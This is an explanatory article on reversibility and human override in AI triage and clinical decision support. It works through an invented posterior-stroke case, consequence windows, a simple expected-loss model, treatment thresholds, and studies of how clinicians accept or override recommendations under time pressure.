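# Reversibility and human override in AI decision support for time-critical clinical decisions

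## Time-critical decisions, AI recommendations and override

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information, warnings or recommendations about a particular patient. Simple versions, such as drug interaction warnings, have existed for decades. Newer systems use machine learning to find statistical patterns in past patients' records and estimate what will happen to a new patient. In much of medicine, there is time to correct a wrong recommendation after a colleague reads the chart or a test result arrives. In an emergency department, the harm may be done before anyone reviews the decision.

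Triage, the sorting of patients by urgency to decide whom staff treat first, is the plainest case of a time-critical decision. Americans make more than 145 million visits to emergency departments each year, according to Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, and demand far exceeds the departments' capacity. A nurse usually does the sorting and, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* (2026), has 3 to 5 minutes to weigh a patient's complaint, vital signs and medical history. A mistake can delay a patient's treatment, and in some diseases the delay causes harm.

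### The acuity scale

A patient's acuity level is the urgency category they receive at triage. Most emergency departments in the United States assign it with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). The nurse works through four decision points, A to D, in the order set out in the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023).

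At point A, the nurse asks whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing or a shock to restart the heart. If so, the patient is level 1 and triage ends. At point B, the nurse looks for signs of high risk: a condition that could easily deteriorate, new confusion, severe pain or distress. Any of these can put the patient at level 2, as can signs of a stroke. If the patient is not assigned level 1 or 2, the nurse goes on to point C and estimates how many types of hospital resource the visit will take. A patient who needs none is level 5, one who needs a single type is level 4, and one who needs two or more is level 3. Several blood tests count as one resource, while a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two. At point D, the nurse checks the vital signs. In an adult, a heart rate above 100 beats a minute, more than 20 breaths a minute or a blood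 oxygen saturation below 92% is a reason to reconsider the level.

Levels 1 and 2 of the ESI indicate danger, while levels 3 to 5 indicate expected workload, on the assumption that the nurse has already ruled out danger. A mistake at decision point B therefore affects the later steps, and the Emergency Nurses Association cites research that puts nurses' accuracy at that point at about 43%. The ESI also sets no waiting times, whereas the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales tie each level to a time within which a doctor should see the patient. A level 3 patient under the ESI waits as long as the queue lasts.

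Under-triage means giving a patient a less urgent level than the condition warrants, and over-triage means giving a more urgent one. Under-triage delays that patient's care, while over-triage uses up beds and staff and may delay care for others. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in Northern California and estimated that nurses under-triaged 3.3% of them (about 176,000 visits) and over-triaged 28.9%. They judged each level by the treatment and resources the patient turned out to need, which nurses cannot know at triage, so the figures measure the distance from a perfect forecast and are weak evidence of carelessness.

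### One patient, from arrival to treatment

An invented case illustrates where software enters this process. A 58-year-old woman suddenly becomes dizzy and begins to vomit at nine in the morning. Her husband drives her to the hospital and pushes her in a wheelchair from the entrance to the triage desk, where they arrive at ten.

She is having a posterior circulation stroke. A clot has blocked an artery that feeds the back of the brain, which helps control balance, eye movements and wakefulness. Klein, Seifert and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Circulation Stroke in Patients With Dizziness*, report that strokes in this region make up 20 to 30% of those caused by a blocked artery. They may not affect the face, arms or speech, which most screening checks look at. Seetge and Tarnutzer (2026), in *Diagnostic challenges in posterior circulation ischemic stroke presenting with acute dizziness*,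 estimate that emergency staff are about three times more likely to miss such a stroke at first than one at the front of the brain.

Some of these misses occur because stroke is an uncommon cause of dizziness. Only 3 to 5% of acute dizziness comes from a posterior circulation stroke, according to *Acute dizziness in the emergency department* (2026), so a nurse or statistical model that defaults to a harmless cause will nearly always be right. Doctors can make the same assumption after a scan. *Navigating the Diagnostic Challenges of Posterior Circulation Ischaemic Strokes* (Aye and Hakim, 2025) describes a 58-year-old woman with sudden vertigo and vomiting whose CT scan was normal. Her doctors provisionally diagnosed migraine or a benign inner-ear disorder, until an MRI showed three small areas of dead brain tissue.

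The triage nurse measures a heart rate of 88, a respiratory rate of 16 and an oxygen saturation of 97%, all within ESI limits. The nurse types "dizziness, vomiting" as the chief complaint.

Suppose the hospital has a system like the one Levin and colleagues describe at three American emergency departments. Some of these researchers work for the diagnostics companies Danaher and Radiometer. The software receives the patient's age, sex, means of arrival, vital signs, chief complaint and active medical problems. It uses these to estimate the probabilities of critical care (a stay in intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery and admission. If the probability of critical care or emergency surgery is high enough, it recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it recommends level 3, 4 or 5, depending on the probability of admission. The nurse sees the recommended level on screen within seconds,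 with an explanation in ordinary language. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* (2026) describes a similar system on trial in nine Shanghai emergency departments. It takes the vital signs from the hospital's records, analyses the wording of the complaint and recommends one of four categories.

The software assigns level 3 to the woman in the wheelchair, and the explanation mentions her normal vital signs. Stroke is not among the outcomes the model predicts, and its inputs do not include a test of whether she can walk. Nobody has seen her try to walk because she arrived in the wheelchair.

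The recommendation takes effect only when the nurse enters a level, and the nurse is free to enter 2. Asking the woman to stand might have been enough to show the need for it, since Klein and colleagues list severe difficulty in walking among the findings that warrant urgent evaluation for stroke. But the queue is long and level 3 fits the nurse's impression, so the nurse enters 3 and under-triages the woman.

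While she waits, the software receives no new information, so the 3 on the department's screen is the same at eleven as it was at ten. Under the Emergency Nurses Association's rules, the nurse can still amend the level if the woman's condition changes before a doctor or other treating clinician sees her, and must record the change, the reason and the action taken. The woman and her husband cannot change the level themselves, but they can call the nurse over.

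At half past eleven her husband tells the nurse that her speech has become slurred and she is seeing double. The nurse finds that she cannot sit upright without support, raises her to level 2, writes down why and fetches a doctor. Entering her vital signs again might not have helped, because they are still normal.

The doctor examines her and orders a CT scan. It shows no bleeding, and at a quarter past twelve the doctor orders a clot-dissolving drug. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026) emphasises rapid treatment with such a drug within 4.5 hours of onset for eligible patients with disabling deficits, whatever their score on the standard stroke scale. Treating patients regardless of score matters for her because the scale omits gait and balance of the trunk, so a patient with a posterior stroke can score low and still be badly disabled. The doctor makes the decision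 with the patient or her family, without the triage software, and can withdraw the order until the nurse gives the injection.

The drug is a reasonable choice because she cannot sit up. Trials have found no benefit for deficits that are not disabling. Klein and colleagues caution that the evidence for reopening arteries at the back of the brain is more limited than for the front, and is strongest when the clot is in the basilar artery, the main vessel of the brainstem.

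### What the software can return

Ashiq, Munir and Yousaf (2026), in *Clinical Applications, Opportunities, and Implementation Challenges of AI in Emergency Medicine*, list alerts, risk scores, prioritisation flags and suggested next steps among the outputs of decision support. To correct mistakes, it helps to sort outputs by what happens when nobody responds.

| Output | An example for the dizzy woman | If nobody responds |
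|---|---|---|
| Risk score | "Probability of admission: 22%" | Nothing happens; a clinician has to decide what the number calls for |
| Warning | "Sudden dizziness and vomiting: consider stroke" | Work usually continues as before |
| Recommendation | "Acuity level 3" | She has no level until the nurse enters one |
| Automatic action | The software places her in the queue for minor cases | She stays there until someone moves her |

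A hard stop is a type of warning that works differently from the entry in the table. It blocks an action, such as signing a prescription, and the clinician cannot simply dismiss it.

Screen design can reduce the difference between a recommendation and an automatic action. The system that Levin and colleagues describe computes risk scores and displays a recommendation. If a hospital set such a system to fill in the triage level beforehand, so that the nurse only had to press a key, the recommendation would come close to an automatic action on a busy night.

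### Override and the time left to correct

An override is a clinician's decision to act against a recommendation or to dismiss a warning. If the nurse had entered level 2 at ten o'clock, that would have been an override. An override can be right or wrong, since clinicians can override good advice as well as bad. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Emergency Medicine*, the emergency physicians Amiot and Potier (2025) argue that staff should keep the authority to override AI triage and that hospitals need structured procedures for doing it quickly. They worry in particular that an unexplained "low priority" label may lengthen a patient's wait or reduce the attention she gets.

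A nurse who has the authority to override an AI recommendation may still not use it. Automation bias is over-reliance on automated advice, in which a clinician follows wrong advice or fails to act because no advice appeared. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention to warnings when most of them are unhelpful. Both can affect a nurse during the same shift, for example when she trusts the recommended triage level but clicks past pop-up warnings.

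How much an error at the desk matters depends on the time left to catch it. The consequence window is the time between a wrong decision and the point after which correcting it no longer prevents serious harm. For the dizzy woman, this window was roughly two and three-quarter hours at most. The wrong decision came at 10:00, and the 4.5-hour limit for giving the drug expired at 13:30. The examination, scan and order took 45 minutes, so someone had to notice the mistake by about 12:45 to treat her in time. This estimate is an upper limit because brain tissue dies throughout the delay.

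The window also depends on which treatments her hospital can offer. The American Heart Association supports the drug for selected patients up to 9 hours after onset if advanced imaging shows tissue worth saving. It also strongly recommends removing a clot from the basilar artery through a catheter within 24 hours in patients with more severe deficits. A hospital that can offer these treatments has longer to correct the same triage error.

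A decision is reviewable if its consequence window is long enough for someone to check and correct it. Reviewability therefore depends on the department as much as on the disease. The decision to assign the woman level 3 is reviewable if nurses reassess waiting patients every hour, but not if nobody checks on them for four hours, even though the stroke, the software and the recommendation are the same.

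"Correcting" a decision can mean several things, and hospitals need separate words for them.

- Order cancellation is withdrawing an instruction before anyone carries it out. The doctor orders the clot-dissolving drug, a radiologist then spots bleeding on the scan, and the doctor withdraws the order before the injection.
- Clinical reversal is undoing or offsetting the effect of a decision on the patient. A patient who has received too much insulin gets intravenous sugar, which brings the blood sugar back up.
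- Software rollback is switching a model off or returning to an earlier version. A hospital finds that the latest update rates dizzy patients too low and reinstates the previous one.

The rollback protects only future patients, so a woman already in the waiting room keeps her triage level of 3 until a person changes it.

### Urgency and irreversibility

The urgency of a decision (how soon someone must make it) varies separately from its irreversibility (how much it limits what can be done afterwards). People often confuse the two, treating every emergency decision as final and every unhurried one as safe.

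Giving oxygen to a patient whose saturation has dropped is urgent and mostly reversible. Staff start it within moments and can turn it down or off if it proves unnecessary, so a wrong recommendation to give it usually does little harm.

Giving a clot-dissolving drug for a suspected stroke is an urgent and irreversible decision. Doctors cannot remove the dose from the blood, and although they can partly counteract it, they cannot restore brain tissue that a haemorrhage has destroyed. About 1% of patients who receive the drug for a condition that only resembles a stroke have a brain haemorrhage with symptoms, according to *Acute dizziness in the emergency department*.

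The decision to start a tablet for long-standing high blood pressure is reversible and not urgent. The doctor can wait a week before prescribing it, and can lower the dose or stop it if the patient feels faint. Planned removal of an organ, such as a gallbladder that causes occasional pain, is irreversible, but it isn't urgent either, so there are weeks to seek a second opinion, repeat a scan or decide against the operation.

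These labels describe giving a treatment, and withholding the same treatment may deserve different ones. Oxygen is easy to stop, but a patient who goes without it for too long can suffer permanent brain damage. Most triage errors involve withholding or delaying treatment. Changing a 3 to a 2 in the record takes a few seconds, but it doesn't reverse the harm caused by the delay. By the time the woman's entry is corrected at half past eleven, she has spent ninety minutes in the waiting room with a blocked artery.

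## How the time left for correction changes the risk of a wrong recommendation

Two models can be wrong equally often and still do very different amounts of harm. Suppose a hospital uses one model to recommend follow-up dates for patients with high blood pressure and another to recommend triage acuity levels, and each is wrong for one patient in twenty. A wrong follow-up date stays in the record for weeks, and a pharmacist, a family doctor or the patient may question it before it causes harm. A wrong acuity level can cause harm within the hour. The error rate doesn't measure how many of these errors someone catches in time to prevent harm.

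The two models may also make errors on different kinds of patients, and an error about a sprained ankle does less harm than an error about a stroke. But even if the errors fall on equally sick people, the consequence window alone can make one model riskier than the other. The size of that difference depends on how quickly delay harms the patient. Researchers have estimated this for several emergencies, but they could rarely randomize the delay, so some estimates are more reliable than others.

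### What delay costs in cardiac arrest, stroke and severe bleeding

Of the conditions discussed here, cardiac arrest has the steepest decline in outcomes with delay. In ventricular fibrillation the heart quivers instead of pumping, and an electric shock can restore a working rhythm. Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination*, used a Dutch registry to study 3,723 people with witnessed arrests of this kind. The first shock ended the fibrillation in 93% of patients who received it within 6 minutes of the emergency call and in 75% of those who received it after more than 16 minutes. Each extra minute was associated with a 6% relative decrease in the probability of leaving hospital alive, or roughly three percentage points, since about half of the patients survived.

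*Cardiac Arrest* gives a steeper figure, the widely stated rule that survival falls by about 10% a minute, but that rule refers to minutes without any intervention. In 84% of cases in the Dutch registry, bystanders or first responders had started cardiopulmonary resuscitation before the ambulance arrived. This matters because, without resuscitation, irreversible brain injury accelerates after about four minutes, according to *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. The Dutch study is observational, but it seems safe to conclude that delay itself lowers survival. The wait for a shock probably depends more on the distance to a defibrillator than on how ill the patient is, and the shock becomes less likely to work as the wait grows.

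For ischaemic stroke, which is caused by a blocked artery, the best-studied delay is the one before thrombectomy, the removal of the clot through a catheter. *Success with incrementally faster times to endovascular therapy (SWIFT-EVT)* (Legere, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) pooled five observational studies. Each hour saved raised the odds of living independently at 90 days by 25% in the first four and a half hours, and by 22% between then and six hours. In the three studies that gave absolute figures, each hour saved raised the share of patients living independently by 4.1 to 5.5 percentage points. A hospital that treats about twenty such patients an hour sooner can therefore expect one more of them to live independently.

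Randomised trial data also link longer delays to worse outcomes. *A Bayesian conditional probability simulation framework for pre-hospital stroke transport decisions* summarises HERMES, a pooled analysis of five trials with 1,287 patients. Among the 390 in whom doctors restored most of the blood flow, the odds of a better outcome were 0.84 times as high with each additional hour of delay. Thrombectomy still showed a significant benefit up to 7 hours and 18 minutes after onset. However, the trials did not randomise the delay, only the procedure. *Treatment time metrics and functional outcomes after endovascular thrombectomy* also points out that most analyses of this kind have used selected trial populations or well-resourced centres.

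In DAWN, one of the later trials, doctors treated patients 6 to 24 hours after stroke onset, and 49% of those who had thrombectomy became independent, compared with 13% of those who did not. DAWN admitted only patients whose scans showed brain tissue still worth saving, so its result is not evidence that an average patient can wait.

The evidence on severe bleeding is better. *Effect of treatment delay on the effectiveness and safety of antifibrinolytics* (Gayet-Ageron, Prieto-Merino and colleagues, 2017) combined the individual records of 40,138 patients from two placebo-controlled trials of tranexamic acid, a drug that slows the breakdown of clots. One trial studied injured people and the other studied women bleeding after childbirth. Immediate treatment multiplied the odds of surviving the bleeding by 1.72. The benefit shrank by about a tenth for every 15 minutes of delay, until none remained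 at three hours. The delay was again not random, but patients at every length of delay were randomly assigned to the drug or placebo, so sicker patients arriving sooner are unlikely to explain the shrinking benefit.

A late correction can even do harm. *Tranexamic acid in bleeding trauma patients* concludes that treatment more than three hours after an injury appears to increase deaths from bleeding, and advises against it. If a nurse discovers four hours after an injury that the software should have recommended the drug for a bleeding patient at hour one, giving it at that point can't correct the error.

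### The dispute over sepsis

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and in septic shock, its most severe form, the circulation fails. Doctors agree that patients with sepsis need antibiotics promptly, but they disagree about how much an hour's delay matters. The disagreement arises from how doctors choose whom to treat first.

*Predictors of mortality available at emergency department arrival* examined 124 trauma patients who needed massive transfusion. Of those who received blood within 15 minutes, 54.5% died, compared with 23.7% of those who waited more than an hour. The early group died more often because staff gave blood soonest to the patients who were bleeding worst, not because quick transfusion killed them. This effect, called confounding by indication, can hide the harm of delay or make fast treatment look dangerous.

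Sepsis records show the same pattern. Liu, Fielding-Singh and colleagues (2017), in *The Timing of Early Antibiotics and Hospital Mortality in Sepsis*, studied 35,000 patients at 21 emergency departments in Northern California. Before adjustment, patients who received antibiotics in the first hour died more often (11.4%) than those treated in the second (9.5%). After the researchers adjusted for age, vital signs, laboratory results and other marks of severity, the direction reversed, and each hour of delay was associated with 9% higher odds of death. The absolute increase in mortality per hour was 0.3 percentage points in the mildest group, 0.4 in patients with failing organs and 1.8 in patients with shock.

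In *Risk of Misleading Conclusions in Observational Studies of Time-to-Antibiotics and Mortality*, Pak, Young and colleagues (2023) analysed the records of 104,248 adults with suspected infection at five hospitals in several ways. The association between antibiotic delay and death changed in size, statistical significance and even direction depending on the adjustments they chose, the longest delay they included and how they grouped patients by severity. In their fullest model, each hour of delay was associated with 7% higher odds of death in septic shock. The estimated increase was 3% for sepsis without shock, with a margin of error that included no effect, and about zero for suspected infection alone. When they no longer assumed that each hour of delay had the same effect, only delays beyond six hours were associated with more deaths in sepsis without shock.

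*Time-to-antibiotics and clinical outcomes in patients with sepsis and septic shock*, a prospective national study of 3,035 patients, found a similar difference between patients with and without shock. Antibiotics within an hour were associated with clearly lower odds of death in patients with shock and a smaller, uncertain reduction in those without it. In children, *Delays to Antibiotics in the Emergency Department and Risk of Mortality* found a higher risk of death when antibiotics were delayed beyond 330 minutes.

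More adjustment may not settle the matter. *Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock* explains that doctors almost always treat the sickest patients at once, so there are no equally sick patients treated late to compare them with. Bias can also make delay look worse than it is, because a frail patient with vague symptoms may wait longer for antibiotics and also be harder to save. The evidence that each hour of delay causes harm is reasonably consistent for patients in shock. For patients without shock, any harm in the first few hours is too small for these studies to measure reliably.

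### A simple model of the window

A small model shows how the window turns the same error rate into different risks. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let p be the probability that a recommendation is wrong and W the length of the consequence window. Staff need a time a to act on a correction, so they must notice the error within W − a. Let d(t) be the probability that somebody notices within time t. An error does harm H if it goes uncorrected and a smaller harm h if staff correct it in time. The expected loss for each patient is then

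p[d(W − a)h + (1 − d(W − a))H]

The first term inside the brackets covers errors that somebody catches, and the second covers the rest. This example uses p = 0.05, H = 1, h = 0.1, a = 5 minutes and d(t) = 1 − exp(−t/10), so staff notice about 63% of errors within ten minutes and 95% within half an hour. That curve is a guess, and there is separate evidence on how often clinicians notice errors in practice.

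| Consequence window | Chance of noticing in time | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| One day | Nearly 100% | 0.005 |
| 60 minutes | 99.6% | 0.005 |
| 30 minutes | 92% | 0.009 |
| 15 minutes | 63% | 0.022 |
| 5 minutes | 0% | 0.050 |

The loss is ten times greater with a five-minute window than with a one-day window, although the model is equally accurate in both. A model that was wrong half the time would cause no more loss with a day for correction than this one causes with five minutes. Most of the change occurs in windows shorter than half an hour. Beyond an hour, extra time barely reduces the loss, because staff have already caught nearly all the errors they will catch.

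Which improvement is worth paying for also depends on the window. At 15 minutes, halving the error rate reduces the loss from 0.022 to 0.011, and doubling the speed at which staff notice errors reduces it by almost as much. At five minutes, noticing errors faster makes no difference, because there is still no time left to act. To reduce the loss in that case, a hospital has to buy a more accurate model or shorten the time that a correction takes.

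### The price of checking first

Checking each recommendation before anyone acts on it can catch errors that would be hard to correct afterwards, but it delays every patient, including the nineteen in twenty whose recommendation was right.

In the five-minute window, where correction afterwards is impossible, acting at once gives a loss of 0.05 H. If a reviewer first spends ten minutes on each recommendation and notices errors at the rate assumed above, the reviewer catches 63% of them. The loss then falls to 0.0216 H if each caught error still causes a loss of h. This is a reduction of 0.0284 H, or about 0.0028 H per minute of review, so review is worthwhile only if each minute of delay harms the average patient by less than that. With a 15-minute window that starts when staff act, the limit falls to about 0.001 H, because staff would have caught some of these errors later anyway. With a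 one-day window, review has no benefit. Review is most useful when windows are short, but delay is often most harmful in those cases.

Simple calculations from the studies' averages put the estimates of harm from delay on the same scale. For tranexamic acid, the odds ratio of 1.72 and the 3.8% of placebo patients who bled to death imply that immediate treatment would save about 1.6 lives per hundred patients, and that each 15 minutes of delay loses a tenth of that benefit.

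| Treatment that the check delays | Harm counted as H | Loss per minute | Compared with 0.0028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First shock in cardiac arrest | Death | About 0.03 | Ten times higher |
| Thrombectomy for stroke | Loss of independence | 0.0007 to 0.0009 | A quarter to a third |
| Antibiotics in septic shock | Death | 0.0003 | About a tenth |
| Tranexamic acid for severe bleeding | Death from bleeding | 0.0001 | About a thirtieth |
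| Antibiotics in the mildest sepsis | Death | 0.00005, perhaps nothing | A fiftieth or less |

In cardiac arrest, waiting for a review does far more harm than the wrong recommendations it would prevent. If each minute removes 6% of the remaining chance of survival, a ten-minute review cuts survival from 50% to about 27%, while preventing a loss of about 3 percentage points from wrong recommendations. In 62% of the Dutch cases, an automated external defibrillator, whose software reads the heart rhythm, gave the first shock without a doctor's review.

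The rest of the table makes too strong a case for stopping to check, because it assumes that a wrong recommendation always leads to the patient's death or loss of independence. Often the patient loses only a treatment that might have helped. If the software wrongly advises against tranexamic acid, the patient loses the 1.6 percentage points of survival that the drug offers. H is then much smaller, and every 15 minutes of delay removes a tenth of it, or 0.0067 a minute, which is more than double the limit. For thrombectomy, DAWN and a similar trial called DEFUSE 3 found gains in independence of 36 and 28 percentage points. Each minute of delay removes between 0.0019 and 0.0033 of those gains, a range that includes the limit. (This estimate is rough because it mixes late-treated patients with early ones.) On these assumptions, a ten-minute check does more harm than good before the drug, and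 about as much harm as good before thrombectomy.

Delay does less harm on average at the triage desk, because the harm is averaged over everyone whose recommendation gets checked. Only 3 to 5% of dizzy patients have a posterior stroke. Even if each of those strokes lost as much per minute as in the thrombectomy studies, the average dizzy patient would lose less than 0.00005 for each minute spent checking everyone's acuity level. The check also takes a nurse away from the queue, so other patients wait longer.

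These calculations bear on a common recommendation. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a proposal about autonomous diagnostic software in sub-Saharan Africa, would forbid any system whose output is final and unreviewable. Patients and clinicians would be able to have a professional review the output before anyone acts on it, however well the system performs. If review happens only on request, it delays only the patients for whom someone requests it, and the dizzy woman's husband could have used that option. Requiring review before every action would cause deaths wherever the delay does more harm than the check prevents. The ten-minute review assumed in the model is also unrealistic where the nearest professional is hours away, as in some of the clinics that most want such software.

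### What the model leaves out

The formula's most serious omission is that software repeats the same error across patients. The formula gives the loss for one patient, and adding it up over a thousand patients yields 50 expected errors. If the errors are independent, the true number will nearly always lie between 30 and 70. But a model that rates dizzy patients too low does so for each of them, on every shift and in every hospital that has installed it. In the extreme case, there is a 5% chance that all thousand recommendations are wrong and a 95% chance that none is. The expected number is still 50, so the formula can't distinguish this case from independent errors, though the difference would matter a great deal to a hospital. The chances of catching an error are also linked across patients. A mistake plausible enough to get past one nurse will probably get past the next, while one nurse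 who notices and reports it may protect everybody who arrives afterwards.

Real reviewers also sometimes overturn correct recommendations, and the model leaves out the resulting harm. If the ten-minute reviewer overturned 3% of the correct recommendations, and each of those mistakes did as much harm as an uncorrected software error, they would cancel the whole benefit of review, even without counting the harm from delay.

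The model also assumes that the window for correction ends abruptly. An error that staff notice in the first minute does the same harm in the model as one they notice in the last useful minute, whereas brain tissue dies throughout. No one at the bedside knows exactly how long the window is. Gayet-Ageron and colleagues cite an audit of a similar trial in head injury, in which staff underestimated the time since injury by 51 minutes on average, so a team that believes it has an hour left may have only ten minutes.

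### Acting before the diagnosis is certain

A doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis can check further or treat anyway. In the 1970s, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out when treating makes sense. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, C the harm of treating a patient who does not, and q the probability of the disease. Treatment then has an expected benefit of qB and an expected harm of (1 − q)C. The two are equal when q = C/(C + B), and above that probability the doctor should treat. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%, so it can be right to treat a patient who very probably does not have the disease.

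At the triage desk, "treating" means giving a patient level 2, and C is the cost of an unnecessary urgent bed. If missing a stroke is thirty times as bad, the threshold is 1 in 31, or about 3%. The dizzy woman's chance of a stroke was already about 3% before anyone had examined her. If software gave her level 3 because she probably had a harmless condition, its recommendation would then be wrong even though the probability was correct. But the same calculation moves most dizzy patients up to level 2, and C rises as the urgent beds fill.

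Delay raises the treatment threshold because it reduces the benefit of treatment. If the benefit falls from nine times the harm to three times, the threshold rises from 10% to 25%, and when benefit and harm are equal it reaches 50%. Tranexamic acid has no benefit after three hours, so no degree of certainty justifies the dose. A cut-off that a manufacturer set assuming prompt treatment will therefore be too low for patients who arrive late.

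In 1980 Pauker and Kassirer added tests to the scheme. A test is worth doing only when the probability of disease falls in a middle band, where the result could change the decision. If waiting for the result does harm, the band narrows from both ends, and some patients who should be tested when there is time to wait should instead be treated or sent home without testing.

### When waiting is the irreversible choice

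The threshold is calculated for a single moment, so it leaves out the value of being able to wait until the doctor knows more. *Metis AI* (2026) summarises the two classic treatments of this value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, there is a "quasi-option value" in staying able to act differently as information arrives. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck generalised the idea in 1994, arguing that any commitment that is irreversible, has an uncertain outcome and can be delayed resembles a financial option, and that committing uses the option up. A doctor who follows a threshold that omits this value will commit too early.

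In a hypothetical case, an operation has a benefit of 10 for a patient whose condition would otherwise get worse and a harm of 6 for a patient who would have recovered without it, and the two are equally likely. Operating today has an average value of 2 (half of 10 minus half of 6). If waiting a month does no damage and shows which patient this is, the surgeon can operate only when necessary, and the average value rises to 5. The difference of 3 is the value of the option to wait.

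In medicine, delaying treatment while monitoring the patient is called watchful waiting. *A Decision Rule for Determining the Optimal Transplant Listing Window* applies this idea to patients with a surgically rerouted circulation who may need a new heart. Waiting has value because a transplant can't be reversed, its outcome is uncertain, and a doctor who does not list the patient today may still do so later. More uncertainty strengthens the case for waiting. *What a Difference a Stochastic Process Makes* describes work on crop pests in which less predictable pest numbers raised the density at which a farmer should start spraying, because the pests were more likely to decline without it.

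A rule that software should, when in doubt, recommend whatever staff can most easily undo works well for a transplant list but can lead to the wrong choice at the triage desk. Level 3 seems cautious because staff can easily amend it, but amending it does not undo the wait. Level 2 takes up a bed and a doctor's attention, but staff can move the patient back down within minutes if she turns out to be well. Level 2 therefore follows Arrow and Fisher's advice to keep options open.

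In the surgical example, if waiting cuts the benefit of the operation from 10 to 4, the plan to wait is worth 2, the same as operating today. Any greater loss makes waiting the worse plan. Waiting is therefore better when information arrives faster than the benefit declines. The literature on watchful waiting mostly covers such cases. *Too much medicine* quotes a definition from the US National Cancer Institute that mentions conditions that progress slowly and treatments whose risks exceed their benefits. Ventricular fibrillation is not such a case, because in ten more minutes the doctor learns little and the patient's chance of survival falls by nearly half.

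Sepsis lies in between, because the guidelines allow more time for some patients than for others. According to *Sepsis*, a recent review, the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2026 guidance recommends immediate antibiotics, ideally within an hour, for septic shock and probable sepsis. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, doctors may investigate first and give antibiotics within three hours if they are still concerned. *Sepsis Bundle Compliance* describes a similar allowance in the 2021 version as watchful waiting. The guidance allows this delay for the patients in whom Pak and colleagues found no clear harm from waiting, and the extra time may spare uninfected patients unnecessary antibiotics.

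Gross, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *Mortality and Antibiotic Timing in Deep Learning-Derived Surviving Sepsis Campaign Risk Groups*, used two deep learning models to sort patients into groups like those of the guideline, based on how likely they were to have sepsis and to go into shock. If a hospital acted on such groups, a patient on the edge of shock whom the software wrongly labelled "sepsis possible, shock unlikely" would get the three-hour allowance, and staff would think they had plenty of time to check the label when they had very little.

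Sometimes neither choice is reversible. *Metis AI* also cites the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in 1979 that when consequences are irreversible, it is rational to give extra weight to the catastrophic ones. This doesn't settle the dizzy woman's case, because the clot-dissolving drug can cause a fatal haemorrhage and the blocked artery can destroy her brainstem. It helps to ask what the next few minutes will reveal and what harm the delay will do. Asking her to stand at ten o'clock would have taken a minute and might have changed her acuity level. The CT scan takes longer, and she loses brain tissue during it, but the delay is justified because the drug would probably make her worse if she is bleeding.

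## How clinicians judge a recommendation under time pressure

The triage nurse saw no reason to ask the dizzy woman to stand, because the recommended level matched the nurse's own impression. To override a recommendation, a clinician has to form a view of the patient, see the advice, notice that the two conflict, check which is right and act on the result. Each step takes time, and missing any of them prevents an override. In experiments, the sequence tends to break off when time is short, because clinicians often decide before the advice appears and people tend to stay close to whatever came first, whether their own impression or the software's recommendation.

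### The first view

Experienced clinicians seldom work through every possible diagnosis. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, summarise psychological research in which experts recognise a familiar pattern and then consider possible plans one at a time. They suggest this habit, which suits emergencies, may explain why a recommendation often fails to influence experts who have already made a judgement.

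An experiment with trauma staff shows how early clinicians can make that judgement. For *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 35 surgeons, physicians and advanced practice providers from six American health systems and gave each 12 cases based on real injured children. A recorded voice read the ambulance report, vital signs and examination findings over about 90 seconds while a clock counted down. Participants then had 30 seconds left to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed neurosurgery. The researchers chose cases that a statistical model had rated as borderline for one of the two treatments.

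In about half of the decisions, participants gave a first answer before they had heard any examination findings. They changed an answer in only 11% of decisions. The clock rarely beat them, since they ran out of time in just 8 of 816 decisions. (These figures come from 34 participants, because one had trouble playing the videos.)

Each participant saw three cases without software and three with a display that collected the findings and marked the abnormal ones. The other six cases had the same display plus a recommendation on each treatment, which appeared when the voice stopped. The researchers simulated the software so that 9 of each participant's 12 recommendations (75%) were right. They told participants that the system could make mistakes, but not how often.

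Participants were more likely to decide correctly with information and recommendations than with no support (odds ratio 1.80, 95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). About 55% of their answers were right without software, compared with 64 to 68% with recommendations. Information alone did not significantly improve their decisions (odds ratio 1.26, interval 0.79 to 1.98). The difference between information alone and information with recommendations was also not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that recommendations add anything to well-organised information. Neither display changed how long participants took to decide.

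### Advice that arrives after the decision

In 134 of the 408 decisions with recommendations, the participant had answered and moved on to the next case before the advice appeared, so there was no recommendation to accept or override.

| What the participant did | Right advice (306 decisions) | Wrong advice (102 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Moved on before the advice appeared | 103 | 31 |
| Kept a right answer chosen earlier | 88 | 29 |
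| Kept a wrong answer chosen earlier | 51 | 26 |
| Switched from a wrong answer to the right one | 15 | 1 |
| Gave a first answer after the advice, and it was right | 29 | 6 |
| Switched to a wrong answer, or gave a wrong first answer | 18 | 8 |
| Gave no answer | 2 | 1 |

Automation bias does not seem to explain most of the 34 wrong answers that participants gave after seeing wrong advice. In 26 cases, they had chosen the wrong answer before the advice appeared and kept it. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one only twice. In the other six cases, they had not answered before seeing the advice. The advice may not have caused those six errors, since participants without software were wrong about 45% of the time.

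Trauma staff usually kept their answers when advice contradicted them, even when the advice was right. Participants who held a wrong answer switched in 15 of the 66 cases (23%) where they received right advice. Those who held a right answer gave it up in 2 of the 31 cases (6%) where the advice was wrong.

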